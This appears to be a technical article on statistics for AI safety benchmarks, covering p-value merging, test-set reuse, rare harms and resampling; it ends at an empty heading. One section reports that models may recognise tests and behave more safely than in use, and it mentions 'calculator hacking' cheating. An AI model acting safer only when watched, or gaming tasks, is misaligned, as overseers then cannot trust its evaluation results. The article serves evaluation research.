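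Counting histories is crude, because some feedback reveals little about the data. Max-information measures how much the chosen version reveals. It is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing that version can raise the probability of any particular dataset. If this is at most k, apart from an error probability β, the evaluator can test at

(α − β)/2^k

instead of α, according to a theorem in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (2018). *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) explains why some such restriction is necessary. Without a limit on how the developer selects the test, no useful correction exists.

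The evidence is mixed on how much harm test-set reuse does in practice. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues cites Kaggle's data science competitions, where entries often score worse on an unused test set than on the one that gave feedback throughout. Studies of image classification suggest less harm. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) rebuilt the test set of a heavily used benchmark and attributed the lower scores to a slight difference between the old and new images, not to years of tuning. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the work to a larger benchmark. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), every model's score fell, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one.

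That is reassuring for rankings but less so for tests against a safety limit, which depend on the harm rate itself. A model's harm rate can rise from 4% to 6%, crossing a 5% limit, without changing its rank.

Choosing the best of several models causes a similar bias without any tuning, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks of capability and response quality. They repeatedly resampled the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its original score. After rescaling to the full number of tasks, they estimated that luck inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks. Private test sets have the same problem, since it comes from sampling noise and not leaked answers.

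On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, about half a standard error. If selection lowered a model's measured harm rate by half a standard error without changing its spread, the false-clearance rate would rise from a nominal 5% to about 13%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best of K candidate changes overstates its true gain:

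(1 − h²) · σ · κ + bias from reusing the selection set

where h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that is real, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. With 20 candidates, κ is about 1.87. If σ is 1.5 points and half the variation is real, the best candidate looks 1.4 points better than it is. Fresh prompts for the selection remove only the last term. To remove the rest, the developer has to measure the winner again on prompts that played no part in choosing it.

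Scoring a tuned prompt on the same questions used to choose it can lead to a wrong decision about whether tuning helped. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions, using two tuning methods. When they scored the best candidate this way, the results averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than a reference calculation. With random search on the law questions, this scoring method was right about whether tuning had helped in only 15 of 44 cases. Part of the gap in scores isn't selection bias, because the reference calculation spreads its weight over several candidates instead of choosing one.

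### Leaked prompts and missing benchmarks

Training on a benchmark's prompts can make a model safer on those prompts without making it safer on others. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 7% of requests in general, but it was trained to refuse half the prompts in a 400-prompt benchmark and now refuses all of those. It would give about 14 harmful responses on the benchmark instead of 28. Under the exact test for compliance with a 5% limit, a model passes if it gives 12 or fewer. This model would pass about 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% without that training. The test's calculation is still correct, but the prompts no longer represent the requests that the limit covers.

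By contrast, if a laboratory omitted the benchmark with the p-value of 0.190 from the earlier set of ten compliance tests, the model would pass the intersection-union test on the other nine. The conclusion would be sound for those nine, but a reader who didn't know about the tenth would think it applied to the whole suite.

In a test for a breach, selecting benchmarks by their results makes the combined p-value invalid. If an evaluator runs 50 independent benchmarks, reports the ten with the smallest p-values and applies Bonferroni's rule to those ten at the 5% level, her false-alarm rate is about 22%. She has to multiply the smallest p-value by 50, because she ran 50 benchmarks.

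### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves more safely, the benchmark's p-value is valid for its harm rate under test but not for its harm rate in use. A model that gives harmful responses to 2% of test prompts will pass a 400-prompt test for compliance with a 5% limit 94% of the time, even if its harm rate in use is 10%. As with a biased judge, adding more prompts makes this error more likely.

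Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied this problem at OpenAI by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing the last reply and having the new model write a replacement. Models showed signs of suspecting a test far less often in these conversations than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in real use.

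The researchers also compared predictions with what happened after release. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. Test recognition alone can't explain this gap, because the difficult prompts are also unrepresentative by design. But the gap is direct evidence that a standard safety score can predict behaviour in use poorly.

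### What merging does to a faulty p-value

Suppose every p-value is too low by at most a constant factor c, so that when the null hypothesis is true,

P(p_k ≤ t) ≤ ct for every t

Then P(cp_k ≤ t) = P(p_k ≤ t/c) ≤ t, so multiplying each p-value by c makes it valid. Let F be twice the average, Bonferroni's rule or any other merging function whose output scales in proportion to its inputs. Applied to the corrected p-values, F gives c · F(p₁, …, p_K), which is valid because its inputs are. Therefore

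P(F(p₁, …, p_K) ≤ t) = P(c · F(p₁, …, p_K) ≤ ct) ≤ ct

When p-values are merged by averaging, the merged p-value has the same bound as its inputs, however many benchmarks there are. With c = 2, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is at most 10%. Fisher's method does not preserve the bound, because it multiplies the p-values and so compounds their errors. If ten independent p-values are each half what they should be, its false-alarm rate at the same level is 62%.

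When the benchmarks have different faults, the bound on the false-alarm rate for twice the average p-value uses the mean of their factors. If the developer tuned on one benchmark through 32 possible histories and the other nine p-values are valid, the mean factor is (32 + 9)/10 = 4.1, and the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is at most about 20%.

Most of the faults above have no useful constant factor. The table gives the error rate of a single test when the model is exactly at its limit.

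| Fault | Nominal 5% test | Nominal 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 groups of 10 prompts, correlation 0.3 | 20% | 5.4% |
| Judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses, not 3% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Normal test for compliance, 400 prompts | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Normal test for compliance, 40 prompts | 13% | 13% |
| Tuning through 32 possible histories | up to 100% | up to 3.2% |

Only tuning inflates the error rate by a fixed factor, 32. With grouped prompts, the factor is 4 at the 5% level, 54 at the 0.1% level and about 6,700 at a level of one in a million. It grows because a normal tail probability shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors. Dividing z by 1.92 divides the exponent by 3.7, so a p-value falls at or below t with a probability of roughly t^(1/3.7). The ratio of this probability to t grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no constant c bounds it at every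 level.

When the individual p-values are faulty, the proof for twice the average p-value still bounds the false-alarm rate at a chosen level α. If G(t) is the probability that p_k is at most t, the expected value of f(p_k/α) is twice the average of G between 0 and α, which is at most α for a valid p-value. For the grouped prompts at the 5% level it is 0.29, so the combined test has a false-alarm rate of at most 29%, for any number of benchmarks and any dependence between them.

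This problem affects Bonferroni's rule more because the rule relies on smaller p-values, where the problem is worse. With ten independent benchmarks that all have this grouping, the rule's false-alarm rate is about 61%, and with 100 it is about 99%.

If all ten benchmarks in the running example had this grouping and the evaluator had ignored it, accounting for it would raise the smallest p-value from 0.004 to about 0.084, so none of the ten would be at or below 0.05. Bonferroni's p-value would rise from 0.040 to 0.84, and twice the average p-value would rise from 0.138 to 0.38.

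### How to obtain valid p-values

For related prompts, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · sum over groups, and over pairs i ≠ j in a group, of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average of all n scores. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, implements this kind of correction. It works well with many groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also contain the true rate too rarely when there are few questions. In their simulations only a Bayesian model of the groups was accurate. Because that accuracy is an average over many possible true rates, it doesn't guarantee a valid p-value for a model exactly at its limit.

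An evaluator who knows the groups can get that guarantee by drawing one prompt at random from each and applying the exact binomial test. If the groups are independent and equal in size, the 40 scores in the example are independent, and the test for a breach rejects at five or more harmful responses. The test loses power because it ignores the other 360 scores. The evaluator can use more of the data by repeating the draw and doubling the average of the p-values. The result is still valid because the doubling accounts for the overlap between draws.

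Benchmarks without labelled groups are harder to analyse. Llewellyn and colleagues infer the groups from the wording of the prompts, but their intervals describe only the average over the groups in the benchmark, so they can't replace a clustered standard error when the limit applies to a wider population of possible groups. On one Garak test, their interval for a model's success rate was 24% to 28%, compared with 22% to 40% from the ordinary method.

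Exact tests avoid the errors of the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues prefer approximate or Bayesian intervals because exact ones are wider than necessary. But an exact test is the better choice for a p-value that will go into a merging function, because the merged result depends on that p-value being valid at every significance level, and no later step restores validity.

The simplest protection against tuning and selection is a set of fresh prompts that the evaluator uses once, after the developer has fixed the model. Xu and colleagues chose the leading model using half the tasks, scored it on the other half, and found that its original score was too high by 2.38 points on average. Where fresh prompts are too expensive, Dwork and colleagues (2015) propose a reusable test set. The developer submits a result from the training data. If it is close to the result on the test set, the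 developer learns only that. Otherwise, the procedure returns the test-set result with added noise. This limits how much the developer learns about the test set from each answer, so the developer can check many more results before the test set becomes unreliable.

Pre-registration guards against selective reporting. Before seeing results, the evaluator publishes the list of benchmarks, the limits, the weights, the judge's instructions and the merging rule. Williams and colleagues did much of this for their predictions about GPT-5.4, writing down three hypotheses and fixing the graders' instructions and the forecasts before looking at the results from real use. They then reported that the first hypothesis failed because the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model (p = 0.66). However, the forecasts weren't made entirely before release,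 because they included a method change made after GPT-5.4 was in use.

No statistical correction can fix the problem of a model recognising tests, and simulated deployment only partly solves it. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that the researchers had first seen in an earlier model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the model's tools behaved. An exact test on the simulated responses would have given a valid p-value for the rate in simulation rather than the rate after release.

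## Which failures can each method detect?

Even if every benchmark's p-value is valid, the merging rules differ in which failures they detect. The table compares them on two invented suites of ten benchmarks, where each benchmark has 400 prompts and a 5% limit on harmful responses. In the first suite, the model fails one benchmark badly (p = 0.0005) and does nothing unusual on the other nine (p = 0.5 each). In the second, it does somewhat badly on all ten (p = 0.02 each). The second and third columns give the merged p-values for these suites. The fourth and fifth give the number of harmful responses out of 400 at which each rule rejects the global null at the 5% level. The fourth column assumes that one benchmark fails while the others stay at p = 0.5, and the fifth assumes that every benchmark has the same number.

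| Rule | One severe failure | Ten mild failures | Harmful responses needed, one benchmark failing | Harmful responses needed, all failing equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 0.90 | 0.040 | never rejects | 30 |
| Geometric | 0.68 | 0.054 | 63 | 31 |
| Hommel | 0.015 | 0.059 | 35 | 31 |
| Harmonic | 0.023 | 0.091 | 35 | 32 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 0.20 | 33 | 33 |

All five rules are valid under arbitrary dependence, and none is best in both suites. But some wrong choices lose much more power than others. When the failure is spread evenly, Bonferroni's rule needs 33 harmful responses per benchmark to reject, and twice the average needs 30. When one benchmark accounts for the whole failure, Bonferroni's rule still needs 33, but twice the average wouldn't reject even if all 400 responses were harmful. The improved versions of these rules change only one of the merged p-values,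 lowering the harmonic rule's from 0.023 to 0.017.

### Why averaging misses an isolated failure

Every p-value in a suite is at least as large as the smallest one, p_min, so the average is too. Therefore

2p̄ ≥ 2p_min

Twice the average p-value is always at least double the smallest p-value, which comes from the worst benchmark. With ten benchmarks, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the p-values add up to 0.25 or less. A single p-value above 0.25 therefore prevents rejection, however small the other nine are.

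The improved arithmetic rule ignores large p-values, but it still can't detect a failure confined to four benchmarks out of ten. Its calibrator never exceeds 2 and equals 0 for any p-value at or above α, so the average can reach 1 only if at least half the benchmarks have p-values below α.

An isolated failure matters most when the benchmarks cover different harms and a good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on another. A model that has stopped refusing requests about biological weapons is dangerous even if it handles insults and fraud perfectly. An evaluator who wants to catch such a failure should use Bonferroni's rule or another rule that responds to a single small p-value.

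Averaging makes more sense when the benchmarks all measure similar behaviour. A single low p-value among nine ordinary ones may then come from a faulty judge or an odd batch of prompts, and the evaluator may prefer a rule that rejects only when most of the p-values are low. A general weakening of refusals, for example after a developer retrains a model for another purpose, would produce p-values more like those in the second suite.

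### Adding benchmarks that agree

The arithmetic rule, which doubles the average p-value, doesn't give a smaller result when more benchmarks with similar p-values are added. Ten p-values of 0.02 give a combined p-value of 0.04, and so do a hundred. That is reasonable if the new benchmarks repeat the old ones, but if they are independent, they supply new evidence that the rule makes little use of.

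Suppose the model's true harm rate is 7% on all ten benchmarks. If the benchmarks are identical, twice the average p-value rejects 37% of the time and Bonferroni's rule 19%. If they are independent, Bonferroni's rule rejects about 87% of the time, because one very bad result among the ten is enough for a rejection. The p-values average about 0.13, so twice the average tends to be near 0.26 and rarely falls to 0.05.

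Vovk and Wang studied this trade-off in a simulation. Each test asked whether normally distributed observations with variance 1 had a mean of zero, when the true mean was d/√n for a sample of size n. Any two tests shared a fraction o of their observations, and the observations they didn't share had correlation c. The correlation between two test statistics was therefore

o + (1 − o)c

They merged the two-sided p-values and recorded how often each rule rejected at the 5% level. Bonferroni's rule did very well when the tests were independent or moderately overlapping, and the arithmetic and quadratic means did well when the tests overlapped heavily. The geometric mean did well in most settings, especially with many tests, while the harmonic mean and the maximum almost always did poorly. Bonferroni's rule was also unstable, giving very small p-values in some runs and very large ones in others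 under the same settings.

Twice the average p-value had about the same typical value at every degree of overlap, because its expected value doesn't depend on how the tests depend on each other. With d = 3, a single p-value averages 0.033, so twice the average has an expected value of 0.067. If an analyst keeps adding independent tests of this strength, twice the average approaches 0.067 and the rule almost never rejects, even though the evidence keeps growing. The geometric rule's value approaches about 0.005, so that rule does reject.

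Vovk and Wang's rule of thumb is to use the arithmetic or geometric mean for highly similar tests and Bonferroni's rule for nearly independent ones. They recommend the geometric mean for cases in between, because it benefits somewhat from independent evidence and still works when tests are similar. The geometric mean therefore suits a suite of partly overlapping benchmarks, provided the failure is widespread. To detect a failure on only one benchmark, the geometric rule in the table needs 63 harmful responses, nearly twice as many as Bonferroni's rule.

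A second simulation, in *Testing with p\*-values*, supports most of this advice. It used correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the geometric rule had more power than Bonferroni's rule when the correlation was strong but less when it was weak. The arithmetic rule did poorly unless the p-values were very strongly correlated. The simulation averaged mid p-values, which count only half the probability of the exact result observed. For 36 harmful responses out of 400, the mid p-value is 0.00043 instead of 0.00057. A mid p-value isn't a valid p-value, but doubling the average of several or applying the geometric rule to them still gives one, so an evaluator working with counts can gain a little power by using them.

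The case against the harmonic mean is weaker. In *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, Chen and colleagues simulated suites of 50 and 200 tests at the 1% level, with strong effects in 2% of the tests, moderate effects in 10%, or weak effects in all of them. Among the rules valid under any dependence, the Bonferroni, harmonic mean, Cauchy and Hommel rules all had good power. Vovk and Wang gave every test the same effect, which suits the harmonic mean less well. They also multiplied the harmonic mean by 2 ln K, where K is the number of tests. For 100 tests, that multiplier is 23% larger than validity requires.

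In *MATCH*, Cai, Guo and Hu (2026) report an apparent counterexample to the rule of thumb. They developed tests for regression models whose outcomes are objects such as probability distributions or points on a sphere. They randomly split the same 200 observations 20 times and merged the 20 p-values so that the result would depend less on any one split. The rule of thumb favours averaging here because all the tests used the same data, but the Cauchy test had the most power, followed by Bonferroni's rule and then the harmonic mean.

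A possible explanation is that Cai and colleagues multiply the prediction errors by new random numbers in each repetition. When the null hypothesis is true, these numbers cause nearly all the variation in the test statistic, so the p-values are close to independent even though the data are the same. The rule of thumb should therefore be based on the correlation between p-values, not on how much data the tests share. An evaluator who sends the same prompts twice could also get nearly independent p-values if the prompts are fixed and only the responses vary by chance.

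### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

Reporting the smaller of the two rules' p-values gives an evaluator two chances of a false alarm. An evaluator who did this would reject in both invented suites, using Bonferroni's rule for the first and twice the average p-value for the second.

If the evaluator could choose from all the symmetric merging functions, she would always report Simes's p-value, the lower bound that Vovk and colleagues proved. Under arbitrary dependence, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level could then reach 26% with 100 benchmarks. Hommel's rule includes the multiplier needed to prevent this, and it is a sensible choice for an evaluator who can't predict the kind of failure. In the table, it detects the severe failure easily and narrowly misses the ten mild ones.

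The evaluator can choose the combining method, the judge and the comparisons to be tested based on anything known before the results, such as which harms the benchmarks cover, how many prompts they share, and whether one serious failure would be enough to stop a release. For example, *SafeStart* (2026), a study of language models that run with only some of their internal components active to save computing time, froze all its settings before assembling 889 new requests. It removed near-duplicates of requests it had already used. It specified the primary judge, the method of attack and three primary comparisons for each of three models, and reported everything else as secondary.

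### Finding the benchmark that failed

Rejecting the global null shows only that the model breaches the limit on at least one benchmark. Closed testing can use any merging rule to identify which benchmarks the model fails. The evaluator tests, for every group of benchmarks, the hypothesis that the model meets all the limits in that group. She names a benchmark as failing only if she rejects the hypothesis for every group that contains it.

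This controls the family-wise error rate, which here is the probability of naming at least one benchmark whose limit the model actually meets. Let T be the group of all such benchmarks. The evaluator can name one of them only if the test for T rejects, because T is one of the groups that contain it. All the null hypotheses in T are true, so a valid test rejects with probability at most α. This bound holds whichever limits the model breaches and however the p-values depend on one another, as long as the merging rule is valid under arbitrary dependence.

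Ten benchmarks form 1,023 groups, and each benchmark belongs to 512 of them, but Bonferroni's rule makes most of these tests unnecessary. The rule rejects a group's null hypothesis if the group's smallest p-value is at most α divided by the group's size. This threshold is strictest for the whole suite of K benchmarks, so the smallest p-value must be at most α/K. If it is, every group containing that benchmark is rejected. The remaining groups have at most K − 1 members, so the next smallest p-value must be at most α/(K − 1), and so on. These are the thresholds of Holm's procedure (Bonferroni–Holm), which *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) also describes as closed testing with Bonferroni's rule.

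The results are easiest to read as adjusted p-values, each of which is the smallest family-wise error rate at which Holm's procedure would name that benchmark. For the running example they are:

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Multiplier | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
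| Adjusted p-value | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Each adjusted value is the larger of two numbers: the p-value times its multiplier, and the previous adjusted value. As before, the evaluator can name only benchmark 1 at the 5% level, but at the 10% level she could also name benchmarks 2 and 3.

In the suite with one severe failure, Holm's procedure identifies the failing benchmark with an adjusted p-value of 0.005. In the suite with ten p-values of 0.02, it identifies none because it relies on Bonferroni's rule. Closed testing identifies all ten, with the same guarantee as Holm's procedure, if the evaluator instead uses twice the average p-value for every group of two or more benchmarks. Each group then gives 0.04 and each benchmark alone gives 0.02, so every test rejects at the 5% level.

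That success is fragile because naming a benchmark also requires rejecting the null hypothesis for every pair that contains it. Twice the average of a pair is the sum of its two p-values, so a single benchmark with a p-value above 0.05 prevents the procedure from naming any benchmark. Vovk and Wang describe a compromise that uses means closer to the minimum. For each benchmark, their algorithm starts with that benchmark alone, adds the others from the largest p-value down, and takes the largest merged value from any step as the adjusted p-value. It doesn't need to test all 1,023 groups, because a group of a given size is hardest to reject when its other members have the largest p-values.

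Chen and colleagues warn that repeatedly merging the p-values and removing the smallest doesn't generally control the family-wise error rate, so it isn't safe to copy Holm's steps with a different merging rule. Suppose nine benchmarks each have a p-value of 0.01 and the tenth has 0.09. Twice the average for the full suite is 0.036, and this shortcut would go on to identify five benchmarks. Closed testing identifies none, because it also covers pairs that the shortcut skips, and pairing any of the nine with the tenth gives 0.10.

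If the evaluator can justify positive dependence, she can instead use Hommel's 1988 procedure, which applies Simes's rule to every group of benchmarks. It detects failures on all ten benchmarks when every p-value is 0.02, but only on benchmark 1 in the running example.

### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a benchmark may contain no examples of them. If the true harm rate is θ and the responses are independent, the probability of no harmful responses to n prompts is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

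θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures on n prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation is usually called the rule of three, and it holds because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%, or about one in 700.

If the dependence between benchmarks is unknown, merging their p-values can't make up for too few prompts. A merging function F that is valid under arbitrary dependence never gives a result below the smallest p-value, s. To see why, suppose all K benchmarks were identical, with a uniform p-value U. F never decreases when an input increases, so F(U, …, U) is at most F(s, …, s) whenever U ≤ s, which happens with probability s. Since F is valid, F(s, …, s) must be at least s. The actual p-values are all at least s, so merging them can't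 give less than s. If every benchmark's p-value is above 0.05, the merged p-value is too. Merging can give a p-value smaller than all of its inputs only if the evaluator knows something about their dependence.

For example, suppose the limit is one harmful response in 10,000, and a model gives no harmful responses on ten benchmarks of 400 prompts each. A test for compliance has a p-value of 0.9999^400 = 0.96 on each benchmark, and no merging function can combine these into a smaller p-value. The test for compliance on every benchmark uses the largest p-value, which is also 0.96. Even if all 4,000 prompts are independent and the model has the same harm rate on each benchmark, the upper bound on that rate is 0.075%, more than seven times the limit.

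It takes far less data to show that a model breaches such a strict limit. In a test for a breach, two harmful responses on one of these benchmarks give a p-value of 0.0008, which Bonferroni's rule raises to 0.008. But the nine clean benchmarks each have a p-value of 1, so twice the average p-value is above 1 and can't show a breach. The geometric rule would need nine harmful responses on the failing benchmark to show one. Averaging is therefore a particularly poor choice for rare, severe harms, because most benchmarks will have p-values of 1 even when the model is unsafe.

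Kaur measures how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s, and finds how much less likely a clean result is under the elevated rate:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

After a clean result, the new odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.07, so even odds fall to about 1 to 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so the odds hardly change. If the acceptable rate is always half the elevated one, reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, about 46,000 when it is 0.01%, and 460,000 when it is 0.001%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum. Rescoring or aggregating the same responses cannot increase the evidence they contain, by a standard result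 in information theory.

Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and argues against dismissing them altogether. As part of this defence, Kaur says that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful response. But a model with that rate would give about five harmful responses, so either result suggests a lower rate. For harm rates below about 0.13%, a single harmful response is evidence of danger and outweighs a clean result.

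Published reports often lack the figures that these calculations need. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. That result, in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, was that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the unit was unclear. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but the share of responses, which matters more to users, can't be calculated.

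A better way to study rare harms is to collect more informative data. Kaur describes a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, with made-up success rates of 90% against unsafe models and 10% against acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean responses to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. However, measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to be unsafe, and the campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the experts try.

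Evaluators can also sample more responses to each prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero with a few samples per prompt and stabilised at higher values only after a moderate number. If a prompt draws a harmful response 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no harmful response is 97% with three samples and 5% with 300. One response per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm rate over many prompts, but it is much less useful for finding which prompts can draw a harmful response.

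*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a cheaper method for harms that are rare even on a single prompt. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards unsafe behaviour, sample its responses, and correct for the steering. This is importance sampling, which rests on the identity

P(harm) = average over the unsafe copy's responses of h(y) · P(y)/Q(y)

where h(y) is 1 if response y is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(y) is its probability under the original model, and Q(y) is its probability under the unsafe copy. A harmful response with a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a thousand under the copy therefore counts as 0.001 of a harmful response. The method can estimate small probabilities from far fewer samples, but only if the copy produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original. If it misses some of them, a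 finite sample will usually give an estimate that is too low.

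## What is gained by using item-level results or e-values?

A merging function needs only one p-value from each benchmark, so an evaluator can use it with published summaries. An evaluator who has the score on every item can estimate from the data how the benchmarks vary together, so she doesn't need a worst-case constant or the assumed correlations of Brown's correction.

### Resampling whole items

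Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model is more harmful than its predecessor. Both models answer the same prompts, and a judge scores each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. For each prompt on each benchmark, the evaluator subtracts the old model's score from the new model's. If the two models are interchangeable, swapping their names on any prompt reverses the sign of that prompt's difference and gives an equally likely set of results.

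The evaluator can therefore generate results that could have occurred under the null hypothesis by reversing signs at random. If she reverses a prompt's sign on every benchmark that contains it, the simulated results keep the overlap between benchmarks. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 method uses resampled data of this kind to judge the smallest p-value:

1. Put related prompts in one group. A prompt that appears in several benchmarks belongs to a single group, together with its rewordings.
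2. Add up the differences on each benchmark.
3. Toss a fair coin for each group. On tails, reverse every difference in the group, on every benchmark, and add up again. Repeat this 9,999 times, which gives 10,000 data sets including the real one.
4. In every data set, give each benchmark a p-value, which is the share of the 10,000 data sets with a total at least as high on that benchmark.
5. Record the smallest p-value in each data set.
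6. The combined p-value is the share of the 10,000 data sets whose smallest p-value is at or below the real one.

Under the null hypothesis, the real data set is equally likely to hold any rank among the 10,000, so the combined p-value is valid. The evaluator can use the average p-value instead of the smallest in steps 5 and 6. The count must include the real data set. Otherwise, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, a result that no simulated data set reaches would get a p-value of 0, which no finite number of draws can justify.

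*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that configure software, uses the sign-reversing step for a single test. Its tasks fall into 14 families, each with a shared workspace, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to assign the signs, few enough to try them all. When comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 assignments gave a difference at least as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0015. The number of groups of tasks limits how small the p-value can be. With four groups there are 16 assignments, so even a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06.

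The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) notes that this is the only assumption, so the test works for scores that are bounded and often tied. For separate prompts with pass/fail scores, equal harm rates guarantee symmetry on a single benchmark, because +1 and −1 are then equally likely. Symmetry may not hold when prompts are grouped, for example by request. Suppose the new model fails on all ten wordings of 1% of requests where the old one was safe, and fixes one wording of another 10%. Its average harm rate is unchanged, but some requests show a large increase in harm and none shows an equally large decrease.

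### How much power resampling adds

The table gives the 5% rejection thresholds for a test on ten benchmarks, for one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics. Resampling approximates the threshold in the correct row without requiring the evaluator to specify the correlation.

| Dependence | Smallest p-value | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 0.007 | about 0.15 |
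| Identical | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unknown (worst case) | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The gain is large when the test uses the average p-value. If the running example's p-values came from comparisons with a predecessor, their average of 0.069 would lead to rejection at a correlation of 0.5, whereas twice the average is 0.138, which would not. The gain is small when the test uses the smallest p-value, unless the benchmarks overlap heavily. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) describes the extreme case, in which tests form blocks and are perfectly dependent within each block. With 100 scores in ten such blocks, the correct threshold is about 0.005, ten times Bonferroni's. The paper proves that the Westfall–Young threshold is asymptotically as good as that of an analyst who knows the dependence,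 provided that the blocks are independent and small and that few null hypotheses are false. The theorem concerns a growing number of tests, so it is only a loose guide for ten benchmarks.

The resampled threshold can also be used to identify which benchmarks fail. Every benchmark with a p-value at or below the threshold counts as a failure. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% if subset pivotality holds, meaning that the joint distribution of the p-values for any set of true null hypotheses is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true.

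Sign reversal only compares two models, and a new model can be no worse than its predecessor when both are unsafe. It doesn't work for a fixed limit such as 5%, because no relabelling of the data leaves a 5% rate unchanged. The evaluator can instead draw whole groups of items with replacement, shift each benchmark's rate to its limit, and recompute the p-values, but the resulting test is only approximately valid. Resampling items also misses errors that don't vary between items. If she estimated the judge's false positive rate once and used it for every benchmark, any error in that estimate is repeated in every simulated data set.

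### An e-value from the raw counts

The proof for twice the average converts p-values into e-values, which have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An evaluator with the raw results can skip the p-values and compute an e-value directly. The simplest is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under a chosen alternative divided by their probability at the limit. For 36 harmful responses in 400, a limit of 5% and an alternative of 8%, it is

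(0.08/0.05)³⁶ · (0.92/0.95)³⁶⁴ ≈ 189

Each harmful response multiplies the e-value by 1.6 and each harmless one by 0.968. If the model's true rate of harmful responses is θ, the expected factor is 1.6θ + 0.968(1 − θ), which is 1 at θ = 0.05 and lower for any smaller θ. So if the responses are independent, the expected value of the product is at most 1 for every model that meets the limit. If the prompts come in related groups, the evaluator can average the factors within each group and multiply only across groups.

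She has to choose the alternative before seeing the results, and the choice matters:

| Alternative | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-value for 36 in 400 | 15 | 79 | 189 | 245 | 195 | 0.4 |

The observed rate of 9% gives the highest e-value, but choosing it after seeing the results would make the test invalid. A bet on 15% gives an e-value below 1, even though the model is well over its limit. To hedge, the evaluator can split her stake equally between the five alternatives from 6% to 10%, which gives the average of their e-values, 145.

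### When to average and when to multiply

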